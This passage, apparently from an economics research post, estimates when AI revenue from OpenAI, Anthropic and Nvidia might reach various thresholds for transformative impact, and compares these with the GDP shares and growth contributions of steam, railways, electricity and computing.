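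Gross booking fits a threshold based on customer spending better, but converting Anthropic's revenue to net booking has little effect on the date. Cloud partners kept about 16% of the sales made through them, and those sales were half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so the partners' cut was about 8% of the total. If that still holds, net booking lowers Anthropic's run rate by about $6.5 billion. With revenue tripling every year, the combined total would reach any threshold two to three weeks later.

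### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

Booking methods became important in autumn 2026, when two very different figures appeared for OpenAI's September revenue. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. On 8 October, news outlets reported that OpenAI had told investors its September figure was almost $50 billion.

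Some sources told Mills that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, which includes sales through cloud partners. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relays a different account from The Information, that a single investor produced the estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The sources disagree about whether OpenAI itself gave investors the higher number.

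Friar's 70% growth figure makes it possible to test both run rates. If OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. Steady growth between those levels would bring in $9.7 billion during the quarter, close to the $10 billion that The Information reported. A run rate of $70 billion at the end of September would imply about $41 billion at the end of June and $13.6 billion of revenue in the quarter, far more than reported. So $50 billion is the right figure on OpenAI's own accounting.

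The implied $41 billion is close to a figure already in the news. Outlets had reported that OpenAI passed $40 billion in mid-August, and an investor could have multiplied that by Friar's growth rate of 1.7 to get $68 billion, near the higher number. This is only a guess, and the other explanation is also possible. If cloud partners were selling about $20 billion a year of OpenAI's models, $70 billion would be a fair estimate of customers' total spending on the models. OpenAI has not published a figure that would show which explanation is right.

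If revenue triples each year, adding the extra $20 billion to a forecast's starting revenue brings every threshold less than seven weeks closer. The effect is much larger if the $20 billion is counted as growth. From mid-August to the end of September, combined revenue rose from $105 billion to about $121 billion if OpenAI's figure is $50 billion, or to $141 billion if it is $70 billion. Annualized, those increases are roughly threefold and more than tenfold growth. The higher rate would make revenue reach $10 trillion two years sooner, only because the accounting method changed partway through.

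The August total still has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Dina reports that the $40 billion included a share of Microsoft's Azure sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. If revenue grew steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion, it would have been about $38 billion in mid-August. Using $38 billion instead of $40 billion raises combined growth since August from 2.4 to about 2.6 times a year and makes the $10 trillion date about four months earlier.

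An unrelated $70 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported in October that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach at least that level by the end of the year. The run rate was still near $50 billion at the end of November, so it would have to grow 40% in December. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* quotes an OpenAI employee saying that the company had mistakenly discounted use of its new models for most users since their launch on 17 November. The revenue lost to that mistake can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

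### Nvidia's revenue

In April 2025, when nearly all revenue figures for AI developers came from leaks and announcements, Erdil argued that Nvidia's revenue was probably the best series to extrapolate. Nvidia is a public company that reports every quarter, and its customers include large technology companies as well as AI developers. Its revenue therefore reflects some AI activity that developers' revenue leaves out, such as AI that a company builds into its own products.

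Erdil's threshold was $20 trillion a year, a rough estimate of what the world pays for work that people can do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, multiplying by about 1.8 to 2.0 each year, it would reach that threshold in seven to eight years, in 2032 or 2033. Erdil considered this unrealistic because Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising in a roughly straight line since early 2023, by about $20 billion every quarter. The table compares that line with Nvidia's reported revenue over the following year.

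| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Annualized | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion | $157 billion | $157 billion |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $176 billion | $177 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $187 billion | $197 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $228 billion | $217 billion |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $272 billion | $237 billion |

Nvidia's revenue stayed on or below the straight line for two quarters, partly because new US export restrictions cut its sales to China, and then rose well above the line. By January 2026 it was about halfway between the straight line and the constant-growth path, which would have reached about $300 billion. Revenue had grown by a factor of 1.73 in a year. At that rate it would reach $20 trillion in late 2033, slightly later than Erdil's constant-growth estimate.

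The date is later than most developer-based forecasts, but Nvidia's revenue doesn't match Erdil's threshold well. The $20 trillion is what employers pay for work, while Nvidia receives only part of what customers pay for AI. If half of customer spending on AI went to Nvidia, AI revenue would reach $20 trillion when Nvidia's revenue was $10 trillion, about fifteen months before Nvidia's revenue reached $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. This omission is becoming more important because Anthropic, according to Ehsan, has committed to using up to five gigawatts of Amazon's chips.

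Nvidia's sales also depend on what its customers expect to earn from AI in later years. In January 2025 its annualized revenue was 24 times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later the ratio had fallen to nine, because the two companies' combined run rate had more than quadrupled while Nvidia's revenue had less than doubled. If both trends continued, OpenAI and Anthropic would together overtake Nvidia in early 2028.

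The main advantage of using Nvidia's revenue has also shrunk now that Anthropic publishes its own quarterly accounts. The combined revenue of the two developers is the closer measure for a threshold based on customer spending. Nvidia's revenue is more useful for checking whether the industry is buying enough computing power for the developers' growth to continue.

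## What level of revenue would mark transformative impact

Published thresholds range from $600 billion in US revenue to $100 trillion worldwide. Forecasters disagree partly because they have different events in mind, such as the full automation of remote work or a large rise in GDP. They also make different assumptions about how much of AI's value sellers can capture as revenue.

### The wage bill for remote work

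Erdil estimated the world's $20 trillion wage bill for remote work in five steps:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages.
3. Remote work is therefore worth about 28% of US GDP, or $7.4 trillion a year.
4. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion.
5. In most other countries, remote jobs make up a smaller share of the wage bill, so Erdil lowered the total to about $20 trillion.

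The 46% comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020). The economists used US surveys of nearly 1,000 occupations and ruled out any that met at least one of 15 conditions, such as working outdoors every day or relying heavily on operating vehicles. The remaining occupations covered 37% of jobs and, because they pay better than average, 46% of wages.

Erdil needed the share of work that people can do through a computer, which differs slightly from the share of jobs that can be done from home. Dingel and Neiman counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, because many schools were teaching remotely during the pandemic. Leaving teachers out would lower the share of jobs from 37% to about 31%. The method also classifies whole occupations, so it counts almost no doctors or nurses, though some of their work, such as writing up notes, needs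 only a computer. Counting teachers raises the estimate, while leaving out this medical work lowers it. If revenue triples every year, raising the threshold by a fifth delays the date by only two months.

Erdil's reduction from $30 trillion to $20 trillion may be slightly too large. It implies that employers outside the US spend about 16% of GDP on remote work, compared with 28% in the US. Dingel and Neiman found that countries with less than a third of US income per person may have only half the share of jobs that can be done remotely. But Britain and Sweden had a larger share than the US, and rich countries produce much of the output outside the US. If the true total is $25 trillion, the date is less than three months later.

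The threshold's assumption that AI revenue would equal the wage bill matters more than any of these corrections. It holds only if sellers charge about as much for the work as people earned for doing it.

### Full automation at low revenue

If AI did all $20 trillion of remote work at a tenth of the wage, its sellers would earn $2 trillion. Revenue that tripled every year would reach $2 trillion by mid-2029. A forecaster waiting for $20 trillion would therefore recognize the full automation of remote work two years late, or never if revenue leveled off before reaching $20 trillion.

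Buyers would probably want more of the work at a lower price, though. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly they respond. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a 1% price cut raises the quantity they buy by about 0.5%. If the elasticity e stays the same at every price and AI costs a fraction d of the wage, revenue is

$20 trillion × d^(1 − e).

The table shows the result when AI costs a tenth of the wage, and the waiting time if revenue triples every year from $130 billion.

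| Price elasticity | Revenue at full automation | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (buyers want no extra work) | $2 trillion | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | $4 trillion | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | $6.3 trillion | 3.5 |
| 1 (total spending stays the same) | $20 trillion | 4.6 |

If the price elasticity of demand is above 1, cheaper AI would bring in more than $20 trillion. Nobody knows the elasticity for remote work as a whole. Spending on AI has risen while prices fell, but the models also improved, so the rise doesn't show how buyers respond to price alone.

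Erdil gives a reason to expect high prices, at least at first. He notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as researching a question online. AI's advantage therefore seems to shrink as it takes on work that people do well. He expects that doing all remote work with AI will at first take at least as much computing power as he estimates the brains of today's remote workers provide. If so, AI may cost nearly as much as a person when it can first do the last remaining tasks.

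This is a good reason to doubt that all remote work will suddenly sell for a tenth of the wage. But it applies mainly to the last tasks that AI learns, and competition will have had years to lower the price of the earlier ones. If half of the work, measured by wages, sold at a tenth of the wage and the other half at the full wage, sellers would earn $11 trillion. So $20 trillion is near the top of the range for the moment of full automation, unless demand is very responsive to price.

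### Greenblatt's threshold and the value multiplier

Greenblatt's threshold is based on output instead of wages. With a value multiplier of 10, $600 billion of revenue corresponds to $6 trillion of US GDP. A high multiplier requires both AI that is cheap relative to wages and new work for the people it replaces. Suppose a company pays $100 for AI to do programming that used to cost $1,000. If the programmers move to equally valuable work elsewhere, the economy gains $1,000 of output, minus whatever else the chips and electricity could have produced, so the multiplier is between 9 and 10. If the programmers stay out of work, the company makes the same products at a lower cost, but total output does not rise and the multiplier is about zero.

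This relationship accounts for most of the gap between Greenblatt's threshold and Erdil's. Dividing Erdil's $7.4 trillion of US remote work by a multiplier of 10 gives $740 billion of revenue, not far from Greenblatt's $600 billion.

Evidence from past inventions suggests that buyers receive most of the benefit. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He measured profits above a normal return on investment, whereas the value multiplier compares output with revenue, most of which covers costs. The multiplier is therefore lower than the 45 obtained by dividing 1 by 2.2%. If AI companies' excess profits were 10% of revenue, Nordhaus's ratio would imply a multiplier of about 4.5. A multiplier of 10 would require excess profits of 22% of revenue. Anthropic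 made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so the ratio can't yet be applied to its accounts.

Recent productivity figures provide a rough test. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $62 billion. OpenAI's rose by about $27 billion from the $13 billion run rate that You and Bye give for August 2025, making the combined increase about $90 billion. If half of that came from the US, a multiplier of 10 implies $450 billion of extra US output, or 1.5% of GDP.

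The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% over the year. A multiplier of 10 would mean AI contributed about 1.5 percentage points of that, leaving only about 0.6 points for every other source of productivity growth. The 2.1% was also at the low end of the range for the past two years, even though AI revenue rose by far more dollars in the second year than in the first. A multiplier of 3 implies a contribution of about 0.45 points, which is too small to distinguish from the usual variation in productivity growth.

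The next table shows how the multiplier changes Greenblatt's threshold. The dates assume that half of the current $130 billion comes from the US and that revenue triples every year.

| Value multiplier | US revenue needed for $6 trillion of output | Date | Implied AI contribution to US growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $600 billion | late 2028 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | $1.2 trillion | mid-2029 | 0.75 points |
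| 3 | $2 trillion | early 2030 | 0.45 points |
| 1 | $6 trillion | early 2031 | 0.15 points |

The productivity figures support the lower multipliers, but they are weak evidence about the future because the gains may arrive late. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), an Economist article published in The Nightly, points out that personal computers raised productivity only after companies reorganized around them. Much of the US productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to improve logistics and inventory management. The article also cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity from AI. The article appeared in February 2026, before most of this year's growth in AI revenue.

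Total GDP is a less useful test at the moment, because building a data center adds to GDP whether or not the data center later proves useful. According to Axios, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI.

### Sales are not the same as added output

Walmart sells about $700 billion of goods a year. That is more than Greenblatt's threshold and over five times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet nobody takes its size as a sign of economic transformation.

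Walmart pays most of its revenue to suppliers, so its own contribution to GDP is much smaller than its sales. It also often grows by winning customers from other stores, which adds little to total output.

AI revenue has both problems to some degree. Much of it goes to suppliers of computing power, and some of it replaces money customers used to spend elsewhere. A company that starts using a coding agent may cancel a software subscription or a contract with an outsourcing firm. If the new service costs as much as the old one and works no better, AI revenue rises and the economy gains nothing. Greenblatt's $600 billion is meaningful only because he assumed each dollar of AI revenue adds far more to output than a dollar of Walmart's sales.

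You and Bye's marker is based on size instead of a multiplier. It is an industry with more than $10 trillion in annual sales, or about 8% of world GDP. But a large industry that develops slowly may not visibly change economic growth. By Erdil's figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, and has since reached a level below $10 trillion. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had for more than a century, according to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

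The speed at which AI revenue is rising makes $10 trillion a more convincing threshold for transformative impact. If revenue were tripling every year when it reached that level, it could add 5.6 percentage points, almost twice the usual annual growth rate, to world growth in a single year. If it took thirty years to reach $10 trillion, the effect in any one year would be much smaller, so a revenue threshold also needs to specify a growth rate.

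### Why automated sectors can shrink as a share of GDP

The AI Futures Project set its milestone as the point when AI revenue makes up more than half of world GDP. Revenue might not reach that level even if AI did almost all the work in the economy.

Machines now do most of the farm work in rich countries, and food has become cheap. People eat only a little more, so they spend a smaller share of their income on food, and agriculture's share of GDP has fallen toward zero. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. Industries that improve quickly shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones, such as childcare, take up more of it, so overall growth depends increasingly on the slow ones.

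Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built a model of how this could apply to AI. Capital, such as machines and computers, performs the automated tasks, and people perform the rest. The economy needs every task, and extra output of one is a poor substitute for another. The ratio of the automated tasks' share of GDP to the share of the remaining tasks is

(β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K / L)^ρ.

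Here β is the fraction of tasks automated, K is capital and L is labor. The number ρ is negative and reflects how poorly one task substitutes for another. Automating more tasks raises the first term. Adding more capital lowers the second, because automated products become so cheap that total spending on them falls.

The two forces push the automated share of GDP in opposite directions. For example, if ρ = −1, machines do half of all tasks, and capital per worker is 2 in the model's units, the ratio is 1/2, so automated tasks make up a third of GDP. If capital per worker rises tenfold and machines still do half of all tasks, the automated share falls below 5%. If machines instead do 90% of tasks, the first term rises from 1 to 81, so an 81-fold rise in capital per worker would leave the automated share at a third.

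Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but the automated share of GDP levels off at about one-third, and workers continue to earn the rest. AI companies would receive only part of that third, because it also pays for factories, robots and all other capital. On this path, AI revenue would never reach half of world GDP. But if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough relative to the rate of investment, the automated share of GDP approaches 100%.

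A technology's share of income can shrink even as its use grows, as has happened with computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Companies use far more computing power than in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown.

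### How much full automation would add to output

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based partly on estimates of how easily companies substitute machines for workers. They call the tasks that hold back production weak links. For example, unlimited software doesn't help a builder much if electricians are still scarce.

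The gains are surprisingly small. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%, or by 2% if σ were 0.5. For automating all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, the formula gives a gain of about 19%, though they write 18%. This gain is very sensitive to σ. It rises to 50% if σ is 0.5, and output more than triples if σ is 0.75.

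In this calculation, sellers' revenue from the automated work falls to zero because the model assumes perfect competition, under which anything in unlimited supply has a price of zero. Real AI companies would still have costs to cover and probably some power to set prices. But the example shows that AI could take over a third of the economy's work and generate almost no revenue.

The 19% also leaves out the gains from people moving into other tasks after AI replaces them. It holds the output of those tasks fixed, so people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing. If they and the capital they worked with all moved into the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output of those tasks would rise by half, and total output would be about 78% higher. But many accountants, for example, would not do well as electricians, so the actual gain would probably be between 19% and 78%.

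The same calculation limits how much Erdil's milestone could raise world output. His $20 trillion of remote work is about a sixth of world GDP. With σ at 0.3, automating all of it would raise world output by about 8% if the displaced workers stayed idle, and by about 30% if they all found equally productive work. Even the higher figure equals only one year of growth at Davidson's 30% benchmark. Sustaining that rate would also require AI to take over physical work or greatly speed up invention.

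In a separate simulation, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up invention, which in turn leads to more automation. If AI continues historical patterns, US growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the faster scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and argues for at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will take over the last tasks that still need people, and revenue figures provide little evidence about that.

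### The revenue needed to raise growth

A forecaster who defines transformative impact as faster growth can derive a threshold directly. When revenue multiplies by g every year and reaches R, the last year's increase is R × (1 − 1/g). Multiplying that by the value multiplier m gives the extra output, E. Solving for R gives

R = (E / m) × g / (g − 1).

Raising world growth from its usual 3% a year to 9% requires an extra $7.2 trillion of output in one year, and raising it to 30% requires an extra $32 trillion. The table gives the worldwide AI revenue needed for this growth if that revenue is tripling every year.

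| Value multiplier | Revenue for 9% world growth | Revenue for 30% world growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 trillion | $49 trillion |
| 3 | $3.6 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 5 | $2.2 trillion | $9.7 trillion |
| 10 | $1.1 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

These figures support You and Bye's $10 trillion. At about that level, AI would nearly triple world growth even if each dollar of revenue added only a dollar of output. If revenue were only doubling each year, every threshold in the table would be a third higher, because a smaller share of each year's revenue would be new.

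The right-hand column is less reliable. With a multiplier of 3, $16 trillion of revenue corresponds to about $49 trillion of added output, or 40% of the current world economy. That is more than remote work alone could add if σ is 0.3. So the multiplier would have to fall before revenue reached that level, unless AI had already spread well beyond remote work.

Most economists expect much smaller effects than either column describes. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve were below 3 percentage points, and the lowest was 0.07. The other two were 18 points, in a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years, and 30 points, in a model that Erdil helped build. Erdil has said he does not expect US growth that fast over the next decade.

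### Matching the threshold to the event

| Event | Revenue that would mark it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all remote work | $2 trillion to $20 trillion worldwide | how AI's price compares with wages |
| AI accounts for a fifth of US GDP | $600 billion to $2 trillion in the US | a value multiplier between 10 and 3 |
| World growth reaches 9% | about $4 trillion worldwide | a multiplier of 3 and revenue that triples every year |
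| World growth reaches 30% | about $16 trillion worldwide | the same, with AI also doing much physical work or research |
| AI sales make up most of world GDP | more than $60 trillion worldwide | prices stay high as automation spreads |

Larsen's range, from $100 billion to $10 trillion at a single company, overlaps with most of these rows. For forecasting faster growth, a threshold of about $4 trillion is probably the best choice, because it assumes a multiplier of 3, which is consistent with recent productivity figures. If revenue triples every year, it will reach that level around the end of 2029. No single level of revenue reliably marks the full automation of remote work, because that could happen at $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

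The multiplier will become easier to measure if revenue keeps growing. Another year of tripling would add about $260 billion to the two companies' revenue. If half of that came from the US, a multiplier of 3 would imply an extra 1.3 percentage points of US growth, which should be visible in the productivity statistics. If productivity growth stayed near 2%, the multiplier would probably be below 3, and the revenue thresholds for faster growth would have to rise.

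## What share of GDP earlier general-purpose technologies reached

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. We can use their history to check the revenue thresholds, which range from Greenblatt's $600 billion, about 2% of US GDP, to the AI Futures Project's majority of world GDP. Spending on most earlier general-purpose technologies reached between 2% and 6% of GDP, and took decades to get there.

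### Spending, investment and dependent output

A technology's "share of GDP" can mean what users spend on it, what investors spend on building it, or the output of the industries that depend on it. These measures can differ by a factor of ten or more, as they did for British steam engines.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Britain had 9.7 million horsepower of steam engines in 1907, not counting locomotives. Each horsepower cost a textile mill about £4 a year, including coal, labor and interest. If that cost was typical, users spent about £39 million a year on steam power, or 1.9% of GDP. A new engine cost about £15 per horsepower, so investment in new and replacement engines was probably below 1% of GDP. But mining and manufacturing, roughly a third of the economy, ran mostly on steam.

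Investment in a technology can also far exceed its revenue, as it did with British railways. Crafts puts their revenue at 1% of GDP for 1830 to 1850. Investment in them peaked at 7% of GDP in the late 1840s, half of all British investment, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. From 1870 to 1910, their revenue was 6% of GDP, and railway capital per worker barely grew.

Revenue extrapolation concerns only users' spending. When people say that steam transformed Britain, they usually have the dependent industries in mind.

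### What users spent on each technology

The railway and computing figures in the table come from Crafts. The figures for US electricity, motor vehicles and telecommunications are approximate and equal industry sales divided by GDP.

| Technology | Share of GDP | Date | Years since first commercial sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain | 1.9% | about 1910 | almost 200 |
| Railways, Britain | 6% | 1870–1910 | 40 to 80 |
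| Electricity, US | 2% | 1929 | 47 |
| Motor vehicles, US | 3% | 1929 | about 33 |
| Telecommunications services, US | 3% | 2000 | about 120 |
| Computers, software and telecom equipment, US | 2.5% of business output | 1996–2001 | about 50 |
| All digital goods and services, US | 10% | 2022 | about 30 for the internet |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, world | 0.1% | late 2026 | 4 since ChatGPT |

The 10% comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which groups hardware, software, phone and internet service, cloud computing and the margins of online shops into a "digital economy". It is higher than the other figures mainly because it combines several technologies. It measures value added, which excludes what digital companies buy from other businesses. Their total sales were about $4.3 trillion, or 17% of GDP, though that figure counts some money twice.

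The motor vehicle figure covers only the vehicles, so adding fuel and repairs would raise it. Even with broader definitions like this, no single technology would reach the tens of percent of GDP that the highest AI thresholds require.

The AI trend is unusual in its speed as well as in the share of GDP it would reach. If AI revenue triples every year from $130 billion, it will pass 2% of today's world GDP in mid-2029 and 6% in mid-2030, less than eight years after ChatGPT's release. British railways, the fastest-growing technology in Crafts's data, took at least 20 years from the first major line to reach 4% of GDP.

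### Investment at its peak

AI looks much less unusual when measured by investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle equaled 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, and that company forecasts imply 2.4% in 2026. It puts the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5%. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) gives 1.4% for AI in 2025 and 1.2% for telecommunications in 2000.

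US railroad investment reached 6% of GDP in the late 1800s, according to an estimate from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025). For US electrification in the 1920s, AIGazine repeats a Melius Research estimate of 4%. This figure is rough because it depends on whether the total includes factory motors and wiring as well as power stations.

| Investment boom | Share of GDP |
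|---|---|
| British railways, late 1840s | 7% |
| US railroads, late 1800s | 6% |
| US electrification, 1920s | about 4% |
| US telecommunications, around 2000 | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| AI, 2025 | 1.2% to 1.4% |
| AI, 2026 forecast | 2.4% |

The AI figures slightly overstate AI's share of GDP because they compare the five companies' worldwide spending, including Amazon's warehouses, with US output alone. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) counts only data centers and chip factories in the United States and estimates a share of about 1% for mid-2025. It also finds that total US investment in information technology had reached 5% of GDP, above its peak in 2000.

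Investment was a poor guide to the timing of revenue in the British railway boom. Investors were right that railways would become one of the country's largest industries, but they spent 7% of GDP a year when railway revenue was a small fraction of that. The canal, railway, electrification and dot-com booms all ended in a fall in investment and a recession, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. A similar fall in AI investment could make revenue arrive years later than forecast, even if AI eventually earned everything its investors hoped for.

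### What the technologies added to growth

Economists often use growth accounting to estimate how much a technology contributed to growth. Between 1870 and 1910, Crafts estimates, the owners of British steam engines received 2.2% of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. If that income reflects what the engines contributed to production, the extra engines raised output per worker by

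2.2% × 3.9% ≈ 0.09% a year.

Steam power also became cheaper to produce, which added about 0.05% a year.

Crafts made the same calculation for railways and compared the totals with estimates for US information technology by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The middle column gives the share of income earned by the technology's capital, such as engines, railways or computers. This understates users' total spending on the technology, which also covers running costs.

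| Technology and period | Capital's share of income | Percentage points added to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 3.3% | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 4.9% | 0.21 |
| Information technology, US, 1974–1990 | 3.3% | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 5.3% | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 6.3% | 1.79 |

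Steam in 1850–1870 and information technology in 1974–1990 had the same share of income, but information technology added almost twice as much to growth because it was improving and spreading faster. After 1870, steam's share kept rising while its contribution to growth fell by almost half. A revenue threshold that doesn't account for how fast the technology is improving will therefore be a poor guide to growth.

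Part of the gap between the two technologies comes from measurement. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, and Crafts estimates that this adds nearly 0.2 points a year to information technology's contribution. There is no comparable adjustment for Victorian steam engines, though the horsepower figures capture some of their improvement.

The same figures give a rough value multiplier for steam. Between 1760 and 1910, steam raised output per worker to about 23% above what it would otherwise have been, so it accounted for about 19% of output in 1910. Users spent about 8% of GDP on steam engines and railways combined that year, so each pound of spending corresponded to about £2.40 of output. This multiplier of 2.4 is much closer to the 3 that recent productivity figures allow for AI than to Greenblatt's 10.

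This estimate could be too high, because growth accounting counts everything that steam capital produced as steam's contribution, even though investors could have put the money to other uses. It could also be too low, because it leaves out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these indirect benefits may have been much larger after 1850.

The US technology policy institute ITIF (2018) cites a study that attributes 30% of US productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 to electricity and the internal combustion engine. ITIF considers this an underestimate because the study covered only some of the technologies' effects.

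### Fogel's railroad calculation

Robert Fogel, an economic historian, asked a different question in the 1960s. He wanted to know how much more the United States would have paid in 1890 to move the same freight without railroads. He called the difference the social saving:

(cost per ton without railroads − cost per ton with them) × tons carried.

*Social savings* (Leunig 2010) describes how much the estimated saving from railroads depended on what they were compared with. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. But canals were already cheap, and compared with canals, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was only about 1% of national income. For shipments within regions, the saving fell as low as 0.8% after Fogel allowed for better roads, some remote farmland going unused, and 5,000 miles of extra canals that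 he thought would have been worth building without railroads.

Fogel extended the method to other freight, but not passengers, and concluded that railroads saved at most 4.7% of gross national product, a measure similar to GDP. A technology can therefore generate a lot of revenue but add little to output if the next best option is nearly as good.

Critics found some errors that made Fogel's estimate too high and others that made it too low. He assumed that people would have shipped the same amount at much higher prices. If shipments had instead fallen in proportion to the price increase, his estimate of the saving on farm goods would have been 28% smaller. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Thomas Holmes of the University of Minnesota objects to the assumption that water transport would have been competitive.

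Paul David argued that cheap transport also let other industries grow large and cut their own costs, which might make the total benefit ten times Fogel's estimate. Leunig calls this a very strong claim because David named no such industries, but he offers Sears as an example himself. Sears's 1897 mail-order catalog had 786 pages, and the company depended on fast, reliable delivery that canals could not provide.

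Fogel's method, applied to AI, would compare the cost of using a model with the cost of having people or ordinary software do the same job. An AI system sold for $100 saves $900 if it replaces $1,000 of labor, but only $10 if it replaces a $110 software subscription.

### The delay before productivity rose

Paul David found that electricity's main boost to US growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Crafts found that steam's came about 80 years after James Watt's engine.

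Factory owners often began by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that for about three decades US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year.

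Early steam engines burned too much coal. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of British power until 1830. High-pressure steam engines became worthwhile in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the 1840s.

Information technology seems to have been quicker. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the information technology era from 1971, and the period of the technology's largest contribution in Crafts's table begins 25 years later. An earlier Crafts paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), found that the contribution was already fairly large before 1995.

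Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread through the economy faster and more evenly than information technology did, so the delays of 80, 40 and 25 years aren't reliable evidence that each technology takes effect faster than the last.

AI could shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganizing itself, and its users already have the computers and internet connections they need. But the $4 trillion threshold for 9% world growth is based on the assumption that each dollar of revenue immediately adds $3 of output. If companies need even five years to reorganize, revenue could reach $4 trillion on schedule at the end of 2029 while growth stayed well below 9% until the mid-2030s.

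An earlier forecast also shows the risk of projecting growth from rapid improvement alone. *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2001) used the histories of electricity and internal combustion to project the future of computers. Because computers were improving much faster than the older technologies had, it forecast productivity growth of perhaps double the twentieth-century rate. US productivity growth instead slowed within a few years.

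### Whether past shares imply a ceiling

The record of earlier technologies gives some reason to doubt that AI revenue will reach tens of percent of GDP. If it levels off at 2% to 6%, it will be between $2.4 trillion and $7.2 trillion a year at today's world output. It could still reach Greenblatt's threshold and the $4 trillion for faster growth, but it would fall short of You and Bye's $10 trillion and far short of Erdil's $20 trillion, which is about 17% of world GDP.

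Half a dozen technologies are a small sample, though, and the reason their shares stayed low matters more than the exact shares. Between 1870 and 1907, British steam power grew almost sixfold, but users' spending on it rose only from about 1.2% of GDP to 1.9%, because the cost of a horsepower halved and the rest of the economy grew.

A low share of GDP is therefore compatible with a large effect, but speed decides how large. Suppose AI spending stays at a fixed share of GDP while each dollar buys more AI work every year. To a first approximation, the gain in output is that share multiplied by the continuous growth rate of AI work per dollar. If AI's share is 2% and each dollar buys twice as much work every year, growth rises by

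2% × ln 2 ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

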